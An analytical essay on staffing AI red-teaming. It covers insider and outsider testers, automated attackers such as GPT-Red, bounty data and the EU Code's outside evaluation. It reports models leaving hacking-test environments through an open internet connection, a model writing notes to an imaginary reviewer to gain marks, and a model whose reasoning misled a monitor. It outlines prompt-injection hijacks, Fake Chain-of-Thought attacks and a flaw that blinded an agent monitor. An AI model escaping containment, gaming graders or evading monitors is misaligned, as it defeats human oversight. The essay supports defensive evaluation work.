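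An automated reviewer can also adopt a false assumption from the system it is checking. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than public evidence suggested.

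Google and Meta have published much less about their cases. Both cite the fault in Irregular's environment, which supports the explanation that a check was missing, but they don't say in their statements what their own staff had assumed or whether earlier tests had shown similar behaviour.

### What outsiders found in 2025

Comparing a developer's tests with those of outsiders might show whether its staff tend to overlook particular faults. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results in August. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.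 VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to jailbreak than chat models such as GPT-4.1.

These results show differences between models more clearly than differences between testers. OpenAI may already have known that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse and decided that the product's other safeguards were sufficient. The testers had also switched off some safeguards and used simulated situations, so a harmful answer in the exercise might never have reached a customer. To identify a blind spot, each company would have to publish what it had already found in its own models, and those findings would have to be compared with what the other company found.

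In July 2025, US government testers from CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT agent after its release and found security flaws that OpenAI's own tests had missed. They had been given early access to learn how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new flaws, which under certain conditions could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

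The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants text containing new instructions for an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI's own testing had evidently missed these flaws, since the product shipped with them. Security researchers had reportedly found seven exploits in the same product, so testers had already examined it with some care. CAISI's advantage may have been its mixture of skills, since the attack combined conventional software security with knowledge of AI agents. Persistence may also have helped, because the team kept working on the problem after initially believing that the protections would hold, a belief OpenAI's engineers could easily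 have shared. OpenAI doesn't describe what its own testers had tried, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they overlooked the flaws, dismissed them or ran out of time.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different requests. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some described product configurations that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering OpenAI's moderation system.

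Many of these reports are poor evidence that OpenAI's staff missed something. The institute often examined unfinished prototypes, and insiders might have found the same weaknesses before launch. It also had access that no real attacker would have. OpenAI disabled its system for banning suspicious accounts, supplied versions of its models without certain safeguards, and let the testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors. Some of the faults the institute found would have been much harder to find without this help.

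OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of work in three campaigns to test its biological safeguards, but it doesn't say how many hours insiders and outsiders each worked or which faults each group found.

CAISI and the UK institute also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic credits them with key findings that helped it strengthen these defences. Because this was again testing of work in progress, it doesn't show that Anthropic's own engineers would have missed what the outsiders found.

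### Why the public cases are a biased sample

A developer has to explain a fault that users notice or that harms another company, but it rarely has reason to announce one that its own engineers find and fix within days. These cases therefore don't show that internal testing usually fails.

Suppose one developer's testers catch 95 of 100 serious faults, and another's catch five of ten. Each developer publishes two of its catches, and four of its five misses become public. Outsiders see the same record for both, two catches and four misses, although the first developer catches 95% of its faults and the second catches 50%.

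Anthropic's August post gives two examples of problems the company caught itself. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, apparently to get better marks, and the company discarded three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. Anthropic described both catches as part of its response to the July incidents, and might otherwise never have described them in such detail.

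The missed faults that become public are also unusual. Hundreds of millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, but slightly worse advice to one group of users might go unnoticed for years. Even the break-ins stayed hidden for months, and Google's case became public almost two months after Irregular told the affected developers.

The four developers' experiences with Irregular are not independent either. Irregular says the later disclosures all concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's first one, so the four should count as roughly one case of the open connection. Counting them separately would make this kind of mistake look more common than the evidence supports.

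Most of the information about causes comes from the companies, which have access to the records but also have reasons to prefer some explanations. A missing test is easy to fix and less embarrassing than a manager who ignored a warning. Anthropic first described an operational failure, then said within six weeks that misaligned models were also involved. An outside investigation could change that account again.

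An investigator would need to know what the testers believed before the fault appeared to attribute a miss to a shared mental model. Ideally, the record would show that several testers worked separately, with suitable tools and enough time, and that none of them considered the fault. None of these cases includes such a record. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and Anthropic's reviewers were worried about long sessions, so both groups had at least thought about the right kind of problem. The open connection is the best candidate for a miss caused by a shared mental model, because people at several organisations apparently relied on the same belief for months without checking it.

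That case also shows that employing outsiders doesn't guarantee different assumptions. Irregular, which had built the environment, was independent of all four developers. The UK institute made a different mistake in July 2026. It deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking exercise and named the networks they could attack, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

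Three days after the exercise began, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the problem within about an hour. The institute knew the connection was open, so it had more reason to watch the traffic than a company that believed its environment was sealed. Irregular has since begun setting up a team of its own employees to challenge its assumptions about security and containment.

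## How automated attackers change the demand for staff time

Developers increasingly leave the repetitive part of red-teaming to software. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human exercises take a lot of time to design and run and yield too few successful attacks to train a model on. Software can produce far more attacks, but people still have to choose its targets and check what it finds.

### Tools that engineers direct

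Engineers direct PyRIT, a tool Microsoft's AI Red Team used on Phi-3, by choosing a type of harm and a strategy. PyRIT then sends a prompt to the target, scores the reply and uses the score to decide what to send next. Microsoft (2024) reports that in one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. That saving covers generating prompts and scoring replies, but not investigating or fixing any problems found. Microsoft describes PyRIT as an aid to manual red-teaming that does the tedious work and shows people where to look more closely.

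Newer tools can also change the strategy. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets an AI coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks. The agent reads the latest results, forms a theory about why some attacks worked, and edits the program. A testing system that the agent can't alter then runs the new version for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score improves.

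### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, in July 2026. It mostly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey its developer or user. An attacker can type them into a chat or plant them in an email or web page that an AI agent will read.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained the attacker and a group of defenders at the same time. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. A round of training works roughly like this:

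1. The system picks a task and a defender to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and a place where it may insert text.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.
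5. The defender encounters the final attack while working on its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward for causing the failure, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could earn the reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses.

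### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The humans were contestants, and nothing indicates that they were OpenAI's engineers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over about three weeks. They had to get an agent to do something harmful and not reveal it to the user. They saw the agent's response immediately and could revise an attack before submitting it for judging. But they divided their time among 13 models with disguised names, and GPT-5.1 was available only in the second of the two main rounds. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

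The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of averages. It can't be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke as a group. Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 for later testing, with at most nine from each scenario, so the contestants must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or nearly a third. Many attacks fail when repeated, even on the same model, and OpenAI's copy of the contest may also have used different settings.

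Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from testing its drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it had access to the target. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to use that access, did better still.

None of this shows how GPT-Red compares with a developer's own engineers. Unlike the contestants, those engineers could spend a full week on one product, read its code and see the model's private reasoning. But some contestants were probably better at prompt injection than most engineers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses.

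GPT-Red also succeeded outside the contest, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### A new type of attack

An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a new class of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought". The attacker writes text that resembles the target's reasoning, and the target acts on it as if the reasoning were its own. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help.

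Human contestants had also used fake reasoning. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, it had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, though several others came close. GPT-Red seems to have developed a much more reliable version, but the two rates are not comparable because the contest's rate covers all contestants' attempts against 13 models, while OpenAI measured the 95% with attacks from a version of the attacker that specialised in this technique.

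The later fall in success partly reflects training on similar attacks, but other tests suggest that GPT-5.6 also learned something more general. It resisted all the human attacks from the contest, although the grading software wrongly counted one as a success. When OpenAI tested the model on strong attacks and on kinds of task left out of its training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. That is an improvement in unfamiliar situations, but many attacks still worked.

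### Which hours shrink and which grow

Automation saves the most time on writing attacks and repeating them. Retesting also takes less staff time, because software can rerun the same attacks after every repair.

Designing the scenarios is still largely human work. For GPT-Red, OpenAI's staff converted existing training tasks into attack scenarios and specified what the attacker could change and what counted as success. Success is difficult to define because no single grader covers all the goals a prompt injection can have, according to an earlier OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AI can do some of this work. In a post about that research, OpenAI describes using a model to suggest goals for an attacker and to help judge whether the attacker achieved them.

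A careless definition of success produces worthless findings. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the defender had instructions not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted that reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers often exploited ambiguities like this, so engineers have to inspect the reported successes and correct the rules.

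Automated attackers can greatly increase the time staff spend on triage. Gautam and colleagues checked three AI judges against 1,100 human-labelled answers. With the first scoring guide, an average of only 66.5% of the answers the judges flagged across three datasets were harmful. A rewritten guide raised this to 91.3%, but the judges then missed 14% of harmful answers, up from 9%. If software flags 1,000 answers and a person takes five minutes to check each one, the work takes 83 hours. About 28 of those hours would be spent on false alarms under the first guide, and about seven under the second. More time would be wasted in an exercise where harmful answers were rarer than in the labelled data.

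In the earlier example of six borrowed engineers, probing took 480 hours and triage took 60. Suppose software did all the probing but found ten times as many faults. If triage grew in proportion, it would take another 540 hours, more than the 480 saved on probing. Software can reduce the triage time by grouping duplicates, but someone still has to take responsibility for each remaining finding and decide what to do about it.

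More findings also mean more repairs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker for the company's browser agent. The attacks it discovered led OpenAI to retrain the model and strengthen the safeguards around it, and showed where OpenAI could improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions. OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for the vending machine when it announced GPT-Red.

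Building the attacker also takes staff time. The GPT-Red paper has 18 authors, and OpenAI had been training earlier versions for about six months. If we guess that each author spent half their working hours on the project during those months, the total was about 9,400 hours. Kulkarni's company would take nearly 15 years to spend that many hours on its quarterly exercises. OpenAI can spread the work over many models, but a small company would do better to use an existing tool.

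### Computing costs and the value of an hour

Computing can cost almost nothing or more than the staff. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 on about 15.4 hours of automated attacks, which produced two sets of 200 test prompts. Their method needed no training of its own. By contrast, OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, but it gives no price.

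Testing agents costs more than testing chatbots because each attempt can involve many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, or $1.84 a run. Running the full set eight times for more reliable results would cost about $320,000. These runs measured the agents' ability rather than their resistance to attack, but a red team working on agents faces similar costs. The table converts the figures into staff time at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

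| Computing work | Cost | Equivalent staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks by Gautam and colleagues | $116 | Under 1 hour |
| 21,730 agent test runs | $40,000 | 267 hours |
| The same runs, eight times over | $320,000 | 2,133 hours |

Agents have also changed what a company gives up when it borrows an engineer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or almost 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day a person worked. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

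If the AI agents an engineer normally supervises stop working while the engineer is red-teaming, the company loses their output as well as the engineer's, and salary becomes an even poorer measure of the cost. The company loses less if a colleague can supervise the agents. The engineer can also use several agents to attack the product being tested, so an hour of red-teaming may achieve more than it used to.

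The 3.1 figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Agents still need supervision. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half required at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In red-teaming, those tasks are probably deciding what to test and judging unclear results.

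### Whether automation removes blind spots

Automated attackers can find methods that human testers overlook. The attacker OpenAI built for its browser agent used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. It could also lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, which a person would find tedious to explore.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much human choices restrict the search. They ran three versions of their agent against GPT-4.1, all starting with the same nine attack techniques.

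| What the agent could change | Average success rate in later rounds |
|---|---|
| Only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique | 46% |
| Settings, and new techniques written as templates | 64% |
| The whole attack program | 79% |

The agent did best when it could abandon the structure people had given it. But even with full freedom, it searched for the same eight categories of harm and couldn't change the scoring. It found new ways to cause harms the researchers had already listed, which doesn't help find harms missing from the list.

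GPT-Red has the same limitation. Its goals include stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, and it was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. It would not have discovered that GPT-4o flattered its users unless somebody had written a scenario that rewarded it for causing flattery. An automated attacker might have found the open internet connection in Irregular's tests within minutes, but only if an engineer had thought to ask it to look for a way out.

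Attackers and targets may also share blind spots because they share training. GPT-Red was derived from GPT-5.5 and was trained against other OpenAI models, which may have helped it imitate their reasoning. But if an attacker, its target and an AI judge have all learned the same wrong dose for a medicine, the attacker may not try to elicit it and the judge may not recognise it as dangerous. The problem is smaller for many prompt injections, because ordinary code can check the outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a file.

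Gautam and colleagues chose judges from three different developers to reduce shared errors. The judges agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they tend to get the same answers wrong. A company could test for shared errors by planting known faults, running attackers based on different developers' models, and counting the faults they miss in common.

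Training a model against an automated attacker also makes that attacker less useful as a test. OpenAI reports that only one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that the model resists the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces, but much weaker evidence that it resists kinds GPT-Red has never learned to produce.

Developers still seek out human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the public contest that OpenAI copied for its comparison ran again in August 2026, the month after the GPT-Red announcement. Several AI developers have since sponsored a three-week bug bounty in which people try prompt injections on agents in the software customers use.

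## Combining insiders and outsiders

Software can write most of the attacks, but a company still has to choose who will decide what to attack and judge the results. Adding outsiders to a team of insiders can reduce the number of faults everyone misses, but somebody has to brief them, give them access and check their reports. The table compares six arrangements, and its ratings are judgements because nobody seems to have tested all six against each other.

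| Arrangement | Main demand on staff time | System knowledge | Assumptions it is likely to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team with its own reporting line | The team's regular hours, plus questions to product engineers | High for the company's systems in general | Some of the product team's |
| Engineers rotated from unrelated products | Diverted hours, including switching | Company tools and habits, but not the product | Most of the product team's, few of the company's |
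| Testers who probe first and read the design documents afterwards | A few extra days | High by the end | Those that come from the documents |
| Briefed outside specialists | Briefing, access and supervision | Whatever the company shares | Many of the company's, fewer of their own field's |
| Exchanges between companies | Hosting one team and lending another | High for such models in general, low for this one | The company's, but not the industry's |
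| Rewards for public bug reports | Triage | Low | The widest range, within the programme's rules |

### Using the company's own staff

Testers on a dedicated team have less reason to keep quiet about a fault if the team reports to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar route for outside evaluators' findings. A senior employee responsible for safety would answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. However, a separate reporting line doesn't remove blind spots, because a team that has spent years testing one company's products may come to share the company's ideas about how those products fail.

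Engineers from an unrelated product bring fewer of the designers' assumptions. Someone who works on a calendar app doesn't know which parts of a medical chatbot its designers consider safe, and so has no reason to skip them. But using these engineers takes a lot of staff time, because they have to leave their own work and learn the product. They may also share beliefs held across the company. Anthropic's security effort of April 2026 drew on many product engineers and still overlooked outside evaluations.

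Changing the order of the work is much cheaper. A tester can spend two days attacking the product as a stranger would, then read the design documents and attack it again. The stranger's attack has to come first because the experiments with flawed examples suggest that people who have seen a design tend to follow it. The company can also roughly measure the value of system knowledge by counting the faults that testers found only after reading. That count will be somewhat too high, since the testers have also had more practice by then. The method doesn't work for engineers who built the product.

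### Bringing outsiders in

Outside specialists can learn a great deal about a system if the company lets them work inside it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic and so become much less likely to monitor it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The METR employee needed that knowledge to find the flaw, which Anthropic's own engineers had missed despite already having it.

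METR had less access at OpenAI, where it and another outside group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site studying how agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Hosting such people takes engineering, security, legal and management time. Evaluators may need vetting, company-managed devices, a supervised workspace and escorts. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this resembles the routine for a new employee. They suggest standard contracts and a single liaison to reduce the work, but they don't estimate how many hours it takes.

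In an exchange, two companies lend each other testers who know how such models work. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with models that were already public. Extending it to unreleased systems would be difficult, because the testers return to a competitor as soon as they finish. By contrast, US law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work with a bank for a year after supervising it. Rival developers may also share the industry's assumptions, as the four that used Irregular's hacking tests apparently did.

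### What browser bugs and bounties show

The best evidence that insiders and outsiders find different faults comes from web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

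The two groups' reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the part of the browser affected and the severity. In Chromium, insiders most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory after releasing it. Outsiders also reported more of the critical faults.

Part of the difference comes from which versions each group examined. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned versions already in wide use, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. Google's and Mozilla's employees may have been able to find the outsiders' bugs but were busy with unfinished versions. The study therefore supports using both groups, but it doesn't show that different assumptions explain the whole gap.

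Outsiders have gaps of their own. The part of Firefox that real attackers exploited most often, XPConnect, appeared fairly rarely in outsiders' reports. (Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited Firefox faults, so this is weak evidence.)

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how the number of outsiders matters. They used data from 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay researchers for reports. The relationship was roughly:

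bugs found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.14 times as many rewarded bugs. In the example of five similar testers, by contrast, each new tester found fewer faults than the last. Maillart and colleagues explain the difference with an earlier theory that every researcher has a slightly different combination of skills and habits of thought, which exposes some bugs in a programme, after which that researcher can expect to find few more there.

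However, the comparison is between programmes, and a large product may both attract more researchers and contain more bugs. Doubling the number of researchers on a small product might achieve much less.

The rate of findings also fell over time. On average, it was proportional to 1/t^0.4, so after ten weeks it was about 40% of the first week's rate. New programmes drew researchers away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping researchers who have already done well. A company that hires outside red-teamers could follow this advice, although it would have to brief each newcomer.

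Public rewards require almost no briefing, but staff still have to reproduce every report, and a launch can bring more reports than they can handle. Total payments also rose about 2.4 times when the number of bugs found in a programme doubled.

### Replacing one of five insiders

In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard faults, each insider misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Five insiders together miss about 30 faults, and four miss about 33.

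If an outsider who misses half of all faults takes the empty place, about 16 of the 33 faults will remain. An outsider with the opposite weaknesses to the insiders, who misses 90% of the easy faults but only 10% of the hard ones, would leave about 3. Missing the easy faults hardly matters, because the four insiders have already found nearly all of them. An outsider's ignorance of the system is therefore much less harmful on a mixed team than on a team of outsiders.

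The benefit has to cover the cost of the insider hours needed to host the outsider. As before, each tester works 40 hours, an hour costs $150 and each remaining fault causes $2,000 of harm. The outsider is assumed to charge $6,000, the same as the insider's time would have cost.

| What the outsider misses | Faults left | Harm prevented by the swap | Hosting hours at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
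| The same as an insider | 30 | $0 | 0 |
| 10% of easy faults, 80% of hard ones | 26 | $6,600 | 44 |
| Half of everything | 16 | $26,200 | 175 |
| 90% of easy faults, 10% of hard ones | 3 | $52,500 | 350 |

Suppose contracts, vetting and accounts take 16 hours, briefing takes eight, a liaison spends two hours a day for five days, and reviewing the results takes six. Those 40 hours equal the time the company saved by using one fewer insider, so the swap doesn't change the total hours diverted. With an outsider who misses half of everything, the swap is worth about $20,000 after paying for the hosting.

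The same 40 hours would cancel almost all the benefit of an outsider who is only slightly better than the insiders at finding hard faults. A company could easily end up with such an outsider if it hires a former employee, or someone who learned red-teaming from the same papers and datasets as its own staff.

The limit on hosting time is also lower when engineers are scarce. If an insider hour is worth $400, the 40 hours freed by the swap are more valuable, but each hosting hour also costs more. The limit for the outsider who misses half of everything therefore falls from 175 hours to about 91. A second swap of this kind gains less. It reduces the faults left from 16 to 9 and is worth about 97 hosting hours at $150 each.

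Delay can matter more than any of these costs. If each day of delay costs $200,000, as assumed earlier, waiting a tenth of a day for the outsider would cancel the $20,000 gain. A company should therefore arrange contracts and access well before it has a model to test.

### Longpre and colleagues' case against relying on insiders

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should also accommodate researchers they haven't hired. Longpre and Appel's summary of the argument, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, distinguishes between a company's own staff, contractors, and researchers who have no contract with the company. The last group can look at whatever they like, but they have little legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, both of which testers may need.

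Many of these researchers therefore don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer. This is a particular problem for AI because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. An in-house team that finds a jailbreak can fix its own product, but nobody else benefits unless the company shares what it found.

Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would reward reports about safety as well as security, and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. Reports of faulty outputs should also include how often those outputs appear, which could save much triage time. But a broader reward programme would bring in more reports, so total triage time could still grow.

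The argument is convincing for flaws that several developers share, because no amount of internal testing at one developer would warn the others. It doesn't measure how many faults in-house teams miss. The paper's 34 authors include people affiliated with HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounty platforms, and with Google and Microsoft.

### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice goes further. Appendix 3.5 commits the companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The evaluator must also be free from the company's control when reaching conclusions.

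A dedicated internal team can't meet this definition, whoever it reports to. Microsoft's red team might not meet it when testing models from OpenAI, given Microsoft's investment in the company. Paid contractors are harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify how much income from one developer amounts to financial dependence, or who may choose the evaluator and decide what to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that in many early "external" audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

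The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission. This helps prevent the company from training a model to pass their tests.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and there must be no known difference likely to make it more dangerous. These conditions depend heavily on what the company foresees or knows,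 so a shared blind spot could lead it to claim the exception in good faith.

A company is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its safety rules. The audit need not involve attacking a model.

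### What Microsoft and Google objected to

Microsoft criticised drafts of the Code in two papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Its German subsidiary sent them to the economics ministry in February and April 2025, according to Germany's public Lobbyregister (2025). Google's German subsidiary reported in its entry that it sent the finance ministry a shorter paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lobbied for the opposite, stating in its entry that the Code should require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

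Microsoft argued on legal grounds that the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose internal or external testing. It cited Recital 114, part of the Act's introductory text. By this reasoning, a code meant to help companies comply shouldn't take that choice away. This is a good argument against making the Code compulsory, but signing it is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Microsoft's argument also doesn't address whether internal testing is good enough.

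Google warned that compulsory outside assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property. The risk is greatest for knowledge that evaluators carry in their heads, because a company can't take it back. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper on access levels that someone who reviews several developers could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. In *Embedded Assessments*, they reply that contracts can impose a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, while the developer's own employees may be able to move directly. Evaluators could then be a smaller risk than staff in some respects. But a waiting period doesn't stop evaluators from passing on knowledge when they move from one client to the next.

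Microsoft objected on security grounds to a provision in the Code's second draft that would have given evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models on request. An attacker who stole an evaluator's login details might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and devices avoid sending login details over the internet. Under the final Code, companies should provide only "adequate" access, and should consider the security risks and protect against them.

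The objections about speed and capacity are harder to answer. Google expected bottlenecks. Microsoft argued that there were few expert assessors and no established standards for judging them, so compulsory assessments would use up scarce safety staff without a clear benefit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports part of this argument. It describes a small number of specialised evaluators who put in only a fraction of the effort that the best internal teams do.

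A rough calculation suggests the shortage is serious but not permanent. Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need outside evaluation for all four of the Code's named risks. At 20 business days each, the 80 evaluations would take 1,600 team-days, or about seven teams working all year. The real number would be higher because launches tend to cluster and a team of biologists can't take over a hacking test. The exception for failed searches prevents a shortage from blocking a launch, but it also means a model may go without outside testing when evaluators are busiest.

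Microsoft did support outside assessment under three conditions: the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available. The Code's exceptions roughly match the first and last conditions. The Code has no exception for a company that believes its own expertise is sufficient, which is sensible because a team with a blind spot doesn't know that it lacks anything.

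Microsoft also opposed a proposal that developers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours, arguing that it would discourage developers from automating work such as red-teaming. The final text calls for "adequate staffing" instead. *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (MLex, 2025) reported that Microsoft had signed the Code by the end of July 2025 and that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had also committed to it. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had signalled general support for the idea.

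### Which arrangement suits which release

An early prototype changes too quickly to justify spending much time hosting outside testers. Atefi and colleagues' findings suggest that faults are easier to find in development versions, so insiders can remove many of them with little effort. It would be sensible to add one or two engineers from another product and have them probe the prototype before they read the design documents.

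For a routine update, the dedicated team can rerun old attacks with software and rely on rewards for public reports to catch some of what it misses. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering shows why this isn't enough. Someone who hasn't followed the update's development could also spend a day testing it. This takes little time, but it is useful only if managers take a vague complaint seriously enough to investigate it.

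When a model gains a new kind of capability, the developer needs specialists in the relevant subject who have been briefed on the system, because neither its staff nor their old tests were prepared for the change. For instance, a company that gives a model control of users' email could bring in fraud investigators. They should attack the system before seeing the company's list of harms. The company can then open a public reward programme at launch. Maillart and colleagues recommend pointing researchers to major changes, where they are more likely to find flaws.

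When a release could cause severe harm, the company should have outside evaluators working inside it well before the launch, with the same access as employees who do similar work and a way to take concerns to the board. The potential for severe harm also makes delay easier to justify. In the earlier case where one in 1,000 of the remaining faults would cause $100 million of damage, replacing one of the five insiders with an outsider who misses half of all faults prevents about $1.3 million of expected harm. If delay costs $200,000 a day, that would be worth holding back the release for six days.
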